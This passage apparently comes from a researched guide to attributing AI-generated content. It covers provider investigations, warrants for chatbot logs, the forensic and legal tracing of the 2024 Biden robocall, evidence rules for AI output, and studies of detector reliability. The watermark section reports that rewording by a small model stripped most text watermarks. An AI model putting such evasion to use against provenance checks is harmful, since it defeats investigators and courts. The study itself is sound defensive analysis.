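The September report describes several real cases. In one, hackers stole an AI API key (a code that lets software use an account) from an organisation's software vendor and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so the key's owner was a victim. In another, an account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

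According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. For each request, a proxy service had opened the account, Moonshot had sent the prompt, and a Kimi user had written it without knowing it would go to Claude.

Investigators may also find real people who seem linked to an operation without being able to determine their role. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed research institute based in Israel. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia, who may have deceived them.

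Legal process can narrow the gap because investigators can use it to obtain records that neither the provider's analysts nor the public can see. In the United States, they can use a subpoena to ask OpenAI for a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. They use process such as a search warrant to obtain prompts, files and outputs. They can then go to the bank, email company or internet provider identified in those records. In Mr Hale's case, a card in his name and a connection from his flat would not rule out his flatmate. A copy of the clip on one man's phone, or proof that the other was at work at 17:42, would help more than further analysis of the account.

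The rules for these requests are still developing. One Homeland Security agent's affidavit cites the Stored Communications Act, which governs when US companies must disclose customers' communications. Stanford CIS (2026) infers that the government, or at least this agent, considers OpenAI subject to the Act and treats ChatGPT's prompts and responses as stored communications, but one agent's citations don't settle the question for the courts.

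### The ChatGPT warrant

The affidavit supported a federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, unsealed in Maine in October 2025. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) called it the first known warrant of its kind. Homeland Security agents wanted to identify the administrator of several child abuse websites. While chatting with an undercover agent, he described his use of ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. According to Gizmodo, the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

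Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that this search was unlikely to produce a false match because it covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect, but the spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the arrest.

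The match alone would have identified only an account. There was reason to think that the administrator was its user because he had presented the prompts as his own in the undercover conversation.

It isn't clear how many investigators could repeat this. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy for law enforcement, a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Police who have only an output cannot do that unless OpenAI agrees to search for it. Pfefferkorn asks how well the company can search for a prompt or response when no account is named, and how far back. In its guidance for civil cases, OpenAI warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, an IP address, a physical address or a phone number alone.

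Government requests for user data are becoming more common. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, by Pfefferkorn's account, and 309 in the second half of 2025. By OpenAI's count, it disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 later requests for non-content data, 62 of the 75 for content and 1 of the 10 emergency requests. These totals exclude national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range, in this case 0 to 249.

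### The privacy cost

A provider has to search every user's prompts to find out who entered a particular one. Pfefferkorn compares this with warrants for the identities of everyone who searched Google for a certain term. A warrant for people who looked up a street address might identify an arsonist, along with party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. The chatbot equivalent, which Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse prompt warrant", could be just as broad. ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time. If one user in a million had entered a certain short prompt, the search would identify about 800 people, and most or all of them would have done nothing wrong.

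Such a warrant could also target people for asking about a protest or an abortion. A narrow warrant avoids much of this harm, but the stored conversations remain available for the next request. Pfefferkorn's rule of thumb is "if you keep it, they will come", and Google eventually stopped storing Android users' location history because of the volume of requests.

Civil litigants, as well as police, seek chat logs. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted, and rejected two users' attempts to intervene, according to Belanger's *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in November a judge ordered the company, over its privacy objections, to give the newspapers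 suing it 20 million anonymised logs, which would still contain whatever users had written about themselves.

A provider's own investigators can also learn a lot about people who never agreed to its terms. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included an engineer's live passwords and surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. Anthropic presents this as evidence that Moonshot was careless with its customers' data, which it is if the account is accurate.

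The case for keeping logs is that the alternatives are poor. Without logs, OpenAI could not have matched the six tweets, and Homeland Security would have had no records to request. Anthropic argues from its biology cases that filters can't reliably distinguish a virologist who wants to cure a disease from one who wants to spread it, so providers need to verify users' identities and keep enough data to notice misuse. That argument applies most strongly to dangerous biology and least to the ordinary conversations that make up most of any log.

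As a compromise, a provider could delete readable conversations after a few weeks but keep a compact fingerprint of each output for longer, along with the account number and the time. The fingerprint would be designed to survive compression. The provider could then check an item that investigators already had, but could not browse past conversations. Such a record would link the councillor's clip to account 4417. It would probably miss the earlier attempt in another voice under account 6033, and it would not contain the prompts or the uploaded recording.

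## The Biden robocall of January 2024, step by step

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a recorded call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded it. By the end of February the press had reported whose software made the voice, who ran the software and who ordered the recording. Emails and payment records support most of this account. Investigators can rarely check an attribution of AI-generated content this thoroughly.

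### A search over 122 engines

Pindrop, which sells software for detecting synthetic voices, published its analysis on 25 January. Its chief executive describes the steps in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). The software removed silence, noise and music from a 39-second recording, reduced its sampling rate to 8 kHz to imitate a phone line, and cut it into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds. It gave each segment a "liveness" score from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the score fell below the threshold of 0.3 and stayed there.

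The 155 scores are evidence that the voice was synthetic, but they don't indicate which engine produced it. They also aren't 155 independent tests. Pindrop named the engine in a separate step, by turning the audio into an embedding, which it calls a "fakeprint", and comparing that with 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. It reported "a 99% likelihood" that the clip came from ElevenLabs, a company whose website clones voices, "or a TTS system using similar components".

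Before the search, Pindrop had decided that the voice was generated from typed text and not by a person speaking through voice-changing software. That was a sensible way to narrow the search, but a mistake could have left the true source off the list.

The call ended with a sentence in a second voice. The firm that placed the calls had added it, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks and investigated the case. Pindrop doesn't mention a change of voice, so its 39 seconds of audio may end before that sentence. Investigators with the full call should remove the sentence before making any comparison, because it could have come from a different engine or from a person.

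### What the 99% measures

Pindrop does not explain how it arrived at 99%. The figure could be the network's output for ElevenLabs, scaled so that all the engines' outputs add up to 100%, or how often the system names the right engine in tests. Most readers would probably take it as the probability that ElevenLabs, or something like it, made this clip, but that depends on how probable this was before the audio was analysed. If Pindrop initially gave all 122 engines equal chances, the audio evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 12,000 to bring one of them to 99%. If it initially considered ElevenLabs as likely as all the others together, a ratio of 99 would be enough.

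The second starting point may be closer to the truth. In a Bloomberg report by Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), digital forensics researcher Siwei Lyu says that ElevenLabs' detection tool is one of the first he tries because the company's software is so widely used. Somebody who guessed ElevenLabs without listening to the call would have had a fair chance of being right.

An error rate would be more useful than any version of the 99% figure. Pindrop could have counted how many phone recordings from the other 121 engines its system wrongly attributed to ElevenLabs, but the post doesn't report this.

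It is also unclear whether the engine search could return "none of these", since Pindrop doesn't mention such a result. If it couldn't, the search was closed-set, and the 99% applies only if the true source was among the 122.

The phrase about similar components extends the claim to some unlisted engines, which makes it easier to defend but less useful. Few commercial developers publish their components, so outsiders can't count the engines it covers. If there were four besides ElevenLabs, all five were equally likely beforehand, and the analysis couldn't tell them apart, the 99% would be split evenly among them, leaving ElevenLabs with about 20%. The phrase doesn't cover an unlisted engine built from different components.

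Later in the same post, Balasubramaniyan omits the clause about similar components and writes that Pindrop had "narrowed down the TTS system used here to ElevenLabs". The FCC also omits it, citing the post as concluding that ElevenLabs' engine generated the message.

Pindrop had a commercial interest in a confident answer. In its post, it invites readers to become partners, and it began working with the call-monitoring company YouMail the day after it identified the engine. Seven months later, the two companies announced a joint service for detecting fake political calls. This interest is a good reason to ask for error rates, though it doesn't show that the finding was wrong.

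### ElevenLabs' own classifier

Pindrop then ran the clip through ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier, a free tool that scores how likely it is that ElevenLabs made a recording. The clip scored 84%. This was the verification step, which tested one clip against one named source.

Bloomberg News ran the same tool on a copy of the call from the New Hampshire attorney general's office and got only 2%. When Pindrop supplied its cleaned version, Bloomberg also got 84%. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, tested the attorney general's copy again in March and got 2%, which the tool labelled "very unlikely". Tuquero also tried two other tools, which test only whether a voice is synthetic. One result was "likely human" and the other was a 69.7% likelihood that the voice was AI-generated.

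The man who made the recording later said that he had used ElevenLabs, so the classifier's 2% score was badly wrong, though not surprising. At launch, ElevenLabs claimed that the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified files, over 90% accurate after changes such as compression or added reverberation, and less accurate after further processing. Its later documentation, ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier*, gives a recall of 80% for unmodified files, which means the tool misses one in five of the company's own unaltered clips. In 2025 ElevenLabs also warned that the tool did not reliably classify audio from its V3 model. A low score for a recorded phone call is therefore weak evidence that the audio was not made with ElevenLabs.

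The 84% is harder to interpret. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum had indicated that the classifier can't detect the company's audio without the raw file, and according to Murphy and colleagues, Balasubramaniyan made the same point. The 84% came from a cleaned phone recording, not the raw file. Pindrop's cleaning seems to have raised the score from 2% to 84%, and it might raise the scores of some clips from rival engines as much. A high score could still be good evidence if cleaned clips from other engines rarely score as high, but neither company reports testing this.

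The second test was only partly independent of the first. A different company built the classifier, presumably from its own outputs, so the two systems probably have different weaknesses. But both tests used the same phone call, and the same team cleaned the audio and already knew which result would confirm its finding. An engine with components like ElevenLabs' might also produce a false match in both tests.

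For these reasons, multiplying the two percentages would be a mistake. It would lower the confidence from 99% to 83%, even though the second test supported the first, which is absurd. Multiplying the chances of error instead, 1% by 16%, suggests a confidence of 99.8%, but only if the tests fail independently and both percentages are measured error rates. ElevenLabs' web page for its *AI Speech Classifier* calls the tool's output both a "match score" and a "probability". The two figures also refer to different claims, because only Pindrop's includes engines with similar components.

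To combine the results properly, an examiner would need to know how often the classifier gives a score of around 84% to clips that the first search correctly matched to ElevenLabs, and how often it gives that score to clips that the search matched wrongly.

### The suspended account

On 27 January Murphy and colleagues reported that ElevenLabs had traced the clip to its creator and suspended that user's account. They cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the company would not comment on specific incidents. CNN later interviewed the man who made the recording and reported, in a story carried by ABC17 News, that ElevenLabs "has said it deactivated the account".

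Neither report explains how ElevenLabs traced the clip. If it found the script in its records, that match would be much stronger evidence than the 99% or the 84%, since two customers are very unlikely to have written the same 100-word message. Pindrop's analysis may have been most useful as a tip, because a provider that can search its records needs only a reasonable suspicion to start looking. ElevenLabs learned of the findings that week.

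The account presumably belonged to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who made the recording for a client, so it would not have led directly to the person behind the calls. The client himself said that Carpenter did not know how the recording would be used. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, so it probably had payment details, but Bloomberg could not find out whether the company had passed them to the New Hampshire authorities.

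### Following the phone calls

State and federal investigators instead traced the calls through the phone network. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. But phone companies can tell which company handed them a call, and an industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, follows those handovers back to the start.

The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office published the results on 6 February 2024 in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update*. The trace led through Lingo Telecom, where many of the calls had entered the network, to a Texas company called Life Corporation and a man named Walter Monk. The office knew of the reports about ElevenLabs but said it could not confirm them. It was still investigating whether anyone else had directed the calls.

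Life Corporation told the FCC, in a subpoena response dated 7 February, that a related firm, Voice Broadcasting, had used Life's equipment to place the calls for its client Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The FCC therefore seems to have had Kramer's name 16 days before Carpenter spoke publicly. Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed, meaning it carried a false caller ID.

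The phone network has its own form of provenance record, in which a carrier attests to the caller ID. According to the FCC (2024), Lingo gave these calls the highest level of attestation, which made other carriers less likely to notice the false number. The handover records were more reliable because they did not depend on what the caller claimed.

On 23 February Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer. Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) describes evidence he also shared with the Associated Press, including a text about a script that Kramer had emailed and a $150 payment from an account in the name of Kramer's father. After the story broke, Kramer had texted him a link to an article with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said Kramer had also told him to delete their emails.

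Kramer admitted his role three days later. He said in an interview carried by Fortune (2024) that he had wanted to "wake up the whole country" to the misuse of AI in campaigns.

The FCC later obtained the emails themselves. Kramer sent the script at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January, and Carpenter returned two versions of the recording at 10:13. By 7:12 p.m. the next day, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

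Since Carpenter said he used ElevenLabs, Pindrop very probably named the right engine. But one correct answer, for one of the most popular engines, can't show how often the method is wrong.

### What the regulator, the jury and the civil court decided

| Proceeding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo Telecom, August 2024 | $1 million settlement | Failure to verify caller ID information properly |
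| FCC against Kramer, September 2024 | $6 million penalty | False caller ID, shown by emails, subpoenaed records and an interview with Kramer |
| New Hampshire against Kramer, June 2025 | Acquittal on all 22 charges | Kramer admitted ordering the calls but disputed that they were crimes |
| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer, November 2025 | $22,500 in damages and an injunction | Kramer did not respond, so the court treated the alleged facts as conceded |

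None of these results seems to have depended on the audio attribution. The FCC's order against Kramer comes closest, because a footnote cites Pindrop's post and NBC's report on Carpenter as sources for the use of ElevenLabs. But the violation was sending false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, and the FCC wrote that such a violation does not depend on what the call contains. The FCC did treat the imitation of Biden as evidence of intent, relying on Kramer's script and his instructions to Carpenter. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it. The penalty would have been the same if the audio had come from another engine. Kramer filed no response, so nobody challenged Pindrop's analysis in that proceeding.

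The FCC's case against Lingo was about the company's own checks on callers. The agency had first sought $2 million. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reports that Lingo also agreed to verify its customers' information more thoroughly.

Kramer at first faced 26 criminal charges (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*). By the trial he faced 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted ordering the recording, so the jury did not have to decide who was behind it. The choice of engine was irrelevant to the charges.

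The jury had to decide whether Kramer's conduct fitted the offences. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports his argument that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll, which the national party had not sanctioned. The defence also said that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Kramer testified that he meant the call as a warning about AI. The verdict does not show which of these points persuaded the jurors, but it gives no reason to doubt who made the recording or how.

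In the civil case, Lingo settled, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) resolved the claims against Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting. Kramer never took part. The same court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) used the FCC's findings as evidence that he had acted knowingly, and proposed $2,500 for each of the three voters, tripled to $7,500. It did not treat the acquittal as an obstacle, because civil claims need less proof. Its reasoning on liability and damages does not mention any audio analysis.

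The district judge accepted the recommendations in November 2025, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. The order bars Kramer from running similar robocall schemes anywhere in the United States. Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case history by lawyers for the voters and the League, lists no later ruling. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay the damages. He has also refused to pay the FCC's penalty.

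## Presenting an attribution to a platform, a regulator or a court

ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account behind the Biden robocall within a week. The FCC took eight months to fine Kramer, and his criminal trial ended almost a year and a half after the call. The timing differed partly because some of these decisions require more proof than others.

| Decision | Standard of proof | Who must meet it | Who can contest the finding | What an error costs |
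|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension or ban | Whatever the provider's own policy sets | The provider, to its own satisfaction | The user, usually by appeal to the provider | An innocent user loses a service, and perhaps income |
| Public accusation | None in advance | Nobody, unless the accused sues | The accused, in public or in a defamation case | Damage to a reputation that a correction may not repair |
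| Regulator's penalty | In the United States, usually more likely than not | The agency | The person or company penalised, before the agency and then in court | A fine, and often publicity |
| Civil judgment | More likely than not | The claimant | The defendant | Damages or an injunction |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecution | The defendant, at trial and on appeal | Prison and a criminal record |

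The risk of making a public accusation depends on where the accused sues. In England, an accuser who defends a statement as true has to prove that it is. In the United States, if the matter is of public concern, the accused usually has to prove that the statement is false.

A regulator may also be pursuing someone other than the user. If the European Commission suspected Corvid's developer of failing to mark Corvid's output, the attribution to Corvid would be central to the case, and the Commission would not need to identify the user.

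### One likelihood ratio, several decisions

Suppose Corvid's developer compares the wording of the threat with other scripts in account 4417, and the result is 500 times more probable if that account made the clip than if another account did. If the other evidence gave the account a 1 in 200 chance of having made the clip, the odds that it did are now 500 to 199, a probability of about 72%.

Whether that is enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. To keep the expected cost down, the developer should act when the probability is above

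C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

where C_wrong is the cost of acting against the wrong account and C_missed is the cost of leaving the right one alone. If the developer thinks that allowing another threat is nine times as bad as locking an innocent user out for two days, it should suspend at anything above 10%. For a permanent ban, it might consider the two mistakes equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In this formula, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and many judges would probably want more than 91%.

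So a probability of 72% is enough to justify suspending the account but well short of what a conviction requires. A court would also have to decide whether Mr Hale himself made the clip, which the platform doesn't need to establish to suspend the account. If there is a 60% chance that he, and not his flatmate, was using the account at the time, the probability that he made the clip is about 43%, and even a civil claim should fail. Raising the probability for the account to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of about 3,800, and the court would still have to decide which of the two men was using it.

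The developer also has to consider how often it makes this decision. If it suspended 1,000 accounts on evidence of this strength, about 280 would belong to innocent users. That may be tolerable if a person reviews each appeal within two days, but not if nobody reads the appeals.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva apply similar reasoning to military decisions based on images or recordings. They propose that a commander should be at least 95% sure that the material is authentic before a strike in a populated area, 85% before one in an uninhabited area, and 70% before a reversible response without force. With a prior probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 99, the probability that the material is authentic is about 92%, which would be enough for the reversible response or a strike in an uninhabited area, but not for a strike in a populated one.

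### Rules 702 and 901

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. The standard for admitting evidence is lower than the standard for proving a case, even in a criminal trial, so a jury may hear an attribution that would be far too weak to convict anyone by itself.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. If the prosecution offers the clip as the message the councillor received, her testimony would normally be enough.

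The claim that Corvid 2.1 made the clip is an expert opinion, which has to satisfy Rule 702. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, has sufficient facts or data behind it, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. To assess the methods, federal judges use five factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals:

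1. whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether standards control how examiners use it
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The factors are a flexible guide, so a method can fail some of them and still be admissible. Some state courts instead use the older Frye test, which depends only on general acceptance.

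A provider's logs can be easier to authenticate. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can authenticate records that an electronic process generated, so nobody from the provider has to testify just to confirm that the records are real. The other side can still object that the information in them is unreliable.

In criminal cases, there are also limits on who can present the finding. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not present another analyst's testimonial statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), writes that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may even rely on such statements, with most apparently saying no. If an employee of Corvid's developer runs the detector and writes a report for the police, the prosecution may therefore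 need that employee to testify. An independent expert who has only read the report may not be a lawful substitute.

### The unfinished rules on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, and it is unclear what happens when no expert testifies. A police officer could upload the councillor's clip to a free online classifier, print the score and hand it to the jury. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. ElevenLabs' classifier gave the Biden call scores of both 2% and 84%, and such a witness might not mention a discrepancy that large.

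The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output offered without an expert. It heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the need for the new rule was speculative, as summarised in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer such evidence without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right, since requiring proof of reliability can hardly make it easier to offer machine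 output without an expert.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. Under the revised text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. In the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

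A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The committee has not approved this draft either, partly because it has found few cases. Only 15 of 931 federal judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), but that count leaves out fakes that nobody challenged.

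On a panel at the committee's October meeting, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson predicted that no scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Anderson added that there is no universal check because every company runs its own watermark (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*).

Rule 901(c) would not affect the councillor's clip if the prosecution offered it as a fake. The rule could matter if Mr Hale were accused over a genuine recording of his voice and claimed that AI had made it. His lawyers might run a generator search, find Corvid 2.1 at the top of the list, and offer that as evidence of fabrication. A judge should be wary of that evidence, because a generator search can return a ranked list for a real voice too.

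### Voice evidence in American courts

Courts have already considered these arguments about voice comparison. In People v. Kelly (1976), the California Supreme Court reversed an extortion conviction that relied partly on voiceprints of anonymous phone calls. The only witness on whether scientists accepted the method was a police officer who had built a career on it, and the court wanted a more impartial one. A developer who vouches for its own detector is open to the same objection about impartiality.

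Other courts admitted voiceprints in those years, so the outcome depended heavily on where the trial was held. The FBI used voiceprints for decades to guide investigations but did not let its examiners testify about them. This was sensible, since a wrong lead does much less harm than a wrongful conviction.

After Daubert, a federal court in Texas excluded voiceprint testimony in United States v. Angleton (2003). Ten years later, a Florida judge excluded two experts who had analysed the screams on an emergency call in the George Zimmerman case. The judge found no evidence that anyone had tested their techniques and shown them to be reliable for that purpose. The ruling is a useful precedent for attribution, because a tool can work well on ordinary speech yet have no known error rate for the kind of recording in the case.

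Courts have considered newer methods less often. In United States v. Ahmed, a federal court in New York held a Daubert hearing in 2015 on an automatic system that reported likelihood ratios, but the defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled. Calibrated voice comparison is therefore a good scientific model for attribution, but there is little American case law on it.

### England and Wales

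In English criminal courts, an expert's subject must be beyond the jury's ordinary knowledge, the expert must be competent, and the opinion must be reliable enough to put before the jury. Practice directions list matters a judge may consider, including the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the margin of uncertainty and whether other specialists have reviewed the work. These overlap with the Daubert factors, though the courts have no direct equivalent of Daubert. An expert's first duty is to the court, and the party that calls the expert must disclose anything it knows that might reasonably undermine the opinion.

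In R v Robb (1991), the English Court of Appeal allowed evidence from a phonetician who relied on trained listening without acoustic measurements, although most specialists thought such measurements necessary. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal held in R v O'Doherty (2002) that acoustic analysis was generally required as well, but English courts have not adopted that requirement.

In R v Slade (2015), however, the English Court of Appeal declined to receive new evidence from an automatic speaker recognition system. The courts thus admitted a method that seldom came with error rates and rejected evidence from one whose errors are at least easy to measure. An attribution expert in England shouldn't assume that evidence will be admitted because it has a published error rate, or excluded because it lacks one.

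### Three text watermarks against Daubert

Tamim and Khan judged the three watermarking methods against the Daubert factors. All three passed on testing and peer review. They failed on error rates, which were high (the detectors missed 70–83% of unaltered watermarked texts) and changed with the set-up. They also failed on controlling standards, because there are no forensic standards for watermarks. They got partial credit for general acceptance, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners don't yet.

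In the study, a small language model then reworded the texts. Among texts whose watermark the detector had found, rewording removed it in 100 of 100 attempts for the green and red method, 41 of 41 for the variant with fixed lists and 58 of 59 for the open-source version of SynthID-Text. These figures are less reliable than the number of attempts suggests, because they come from repeated rewordings of only nine, five and six original texts respectively.

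Small samples, small models and the lack of a test on Google's production detector also limit the study. The texts were only 50 tokens long, which alone may explain many of the misses. With green and red lists of equal size and a threshold of 4, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to pass. A text with 70% green tokens would fail at 50 tokens but pass at 100.

A high miss rate also weakens a positive result less than Tamim and Khan suggest. The green and red detector found 30% of marked texts and flagged none of 237 unmarked ones, which puts its false-positive rate below about 1.6%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 19 or more. The SynthID version found 20% of marked texts and flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, so its ratio is only 3.7. A negative result from any of the three detectors is almost no evidence that a text is unmarked.

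The paper opens with an imagined trial in which a defence lawyer defeats the prosecution's case by rewording its text and showing that the watermark has gone. But rewording a copy doesn't affect the watermark in the original text, which is still in evidence. The demonstration would show that an offender could have removed the mark, but it wouldn't explain how the mark got there.

The failure on error rates is still serious. The SynthID version's scores ran only from 0.487 to 0.558, and moving its threshold of 0.5 up or down by 10% changed 93.6% of the verdicts. An expert could not defend a verdict that depends so heavily on the choice of threshold. Tamim and Khan also found that the fixed-list method scored as "conditionally" ready for forensic use on their own 60-point scorecard, although it missed the most texts. They take this as a warning against relying on scorecards, and a judge might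 reasonably be as wary of a count of Daubert factors.

### A minimum ratio, or a second detector

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a likelihood ratio of at least 10 as a threshold for Rule 901. On the figures above, a hit from the green and red detector would meet it, but one from the SynthID version would not. No court has adopted this threshold, and it is modest, since a ratio of 10 raises a prior probability of 1% to only about 9%. For audits under the EU's AI Act, they would require a detector to find 70% of marked items at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which implies a ratio of 7,000.

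Their method of calculating the ratio for court is less convincing. It combines scores for the provenance record, the watermark and a cryptographic proof of which model ran into one number, L, and then treats L/(1 − L) as the likelihood ratio. A combined score of 0.91 therefore becomes a ratio of about 10, whether or not such scores are ten times as common when the claim is true as when it is false. Calibration is meant to prevent this error. The formula also cannot count evidence against a claim, because a failed check leaves the score unchanged.

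Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, suggests requiring detectors to agree. This resembles the Scottish rule that the prosecution in a criminal case must prove each crucial fact with evidence from at least two independent sources. Ali ran five detectors on 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 200 real photographs.

| Rule for calling an image AI-generated | AI images found | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
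|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five detectors says so | 98% | 28% |
| At least two say so | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three say so | 69% | 0% |
| The best single detector says so | 84% | 0% |

The drop from 28% to 2% overstates the benefit of corroboration, because the 28% combines the mistakes of every detector. The best detector, a commercial service from Hive, wrongly flagged none of the photographs. Because there were only 200 of them, its true rate of false flags is probably below 1.8%, not necessarily zero. The photographs were also at least 12 years old, and may have been easier to classify than recent ones.

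The test does give some idea of whether detectors make the same mistakes. Two open-source detectors wrongly flagged 19% and 11% of the 200 real photographs. If their errors were independent, about four photographs should have been flagged by both, and about four were. On a set of 2,000 photographs, independence would predict about 18 shared errors, but there were at least 32. Agreement between two detectors was therefore good evidence, though weaker than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

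Ali tested whether images were synthetic, which is easier than identifying their source. Hive's tool also names a likely generator, and it ranked GPT-Image-2 first for 117 of the 168 AI images it detected, or about 70%. All the AI images supposedly came from that generator, so the experiment can't measure how often the tool names GPT-Image-2 when another generator made the image. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the attribution.

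For the councillor's clip, a log entry or a payment record would be better corroboration than a second detector.

### What the defence needs

A defence expert who receives only the generator's name and a score can test almost nothing. The following would allow a proper check.

| Material | What the defence can find out |
|---|---|
| The file as the recipient received it, and every processed copy | Whether cleaning or conversion changed the result |
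| The full candidate list, with the scores of the rejected candidates | Whether a likely source was missing, and how close the rivals came |
| A record of every search and repeated test | Whether the analysts kept trying until something matched |
| The reference samples and control clips | Whether they resemble the clip in the case |
| Error rates, with separate figures for sibling models | Whether the result supports a version or only a family |
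| The exact generator, detector and settings | Whether somebody else can repeat the result |
| A way to run the detector on new samples | Whether it accepts clips that it should reject |

Results for the other candidates can help either side, but they are easy to overlook because the prosecution may see them as irrelevant. In the earlier search of 200 generators, the probability that Corvid 2.1 was the source was 27% from its own result alone and 56% once the other 199 had failed verification. If several others had also passed, the probability would have been lower, and a report that left out their results would have been misleading.

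The draft note to Rule 707 covers many of the same points. According to Furman, courts would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access, for example through research licences. Although the rule is stalled, an expert who prepares for these questions will also be better prepared for a hearing under Rule 702.

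Preservation has to start long before trial, because a provider may retire Corvid 2.1 within months and a hosted detector can change without notice. For example, Ali found no SynthID watermarks in GPT-Image-2 images posted on X from 21 to 24 April 2026, then found them in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April. OpenAI did not announce the change until 19 May. An expert who relied on the announcement date would have misjudged what a missing watermark meant for an image made in early May.

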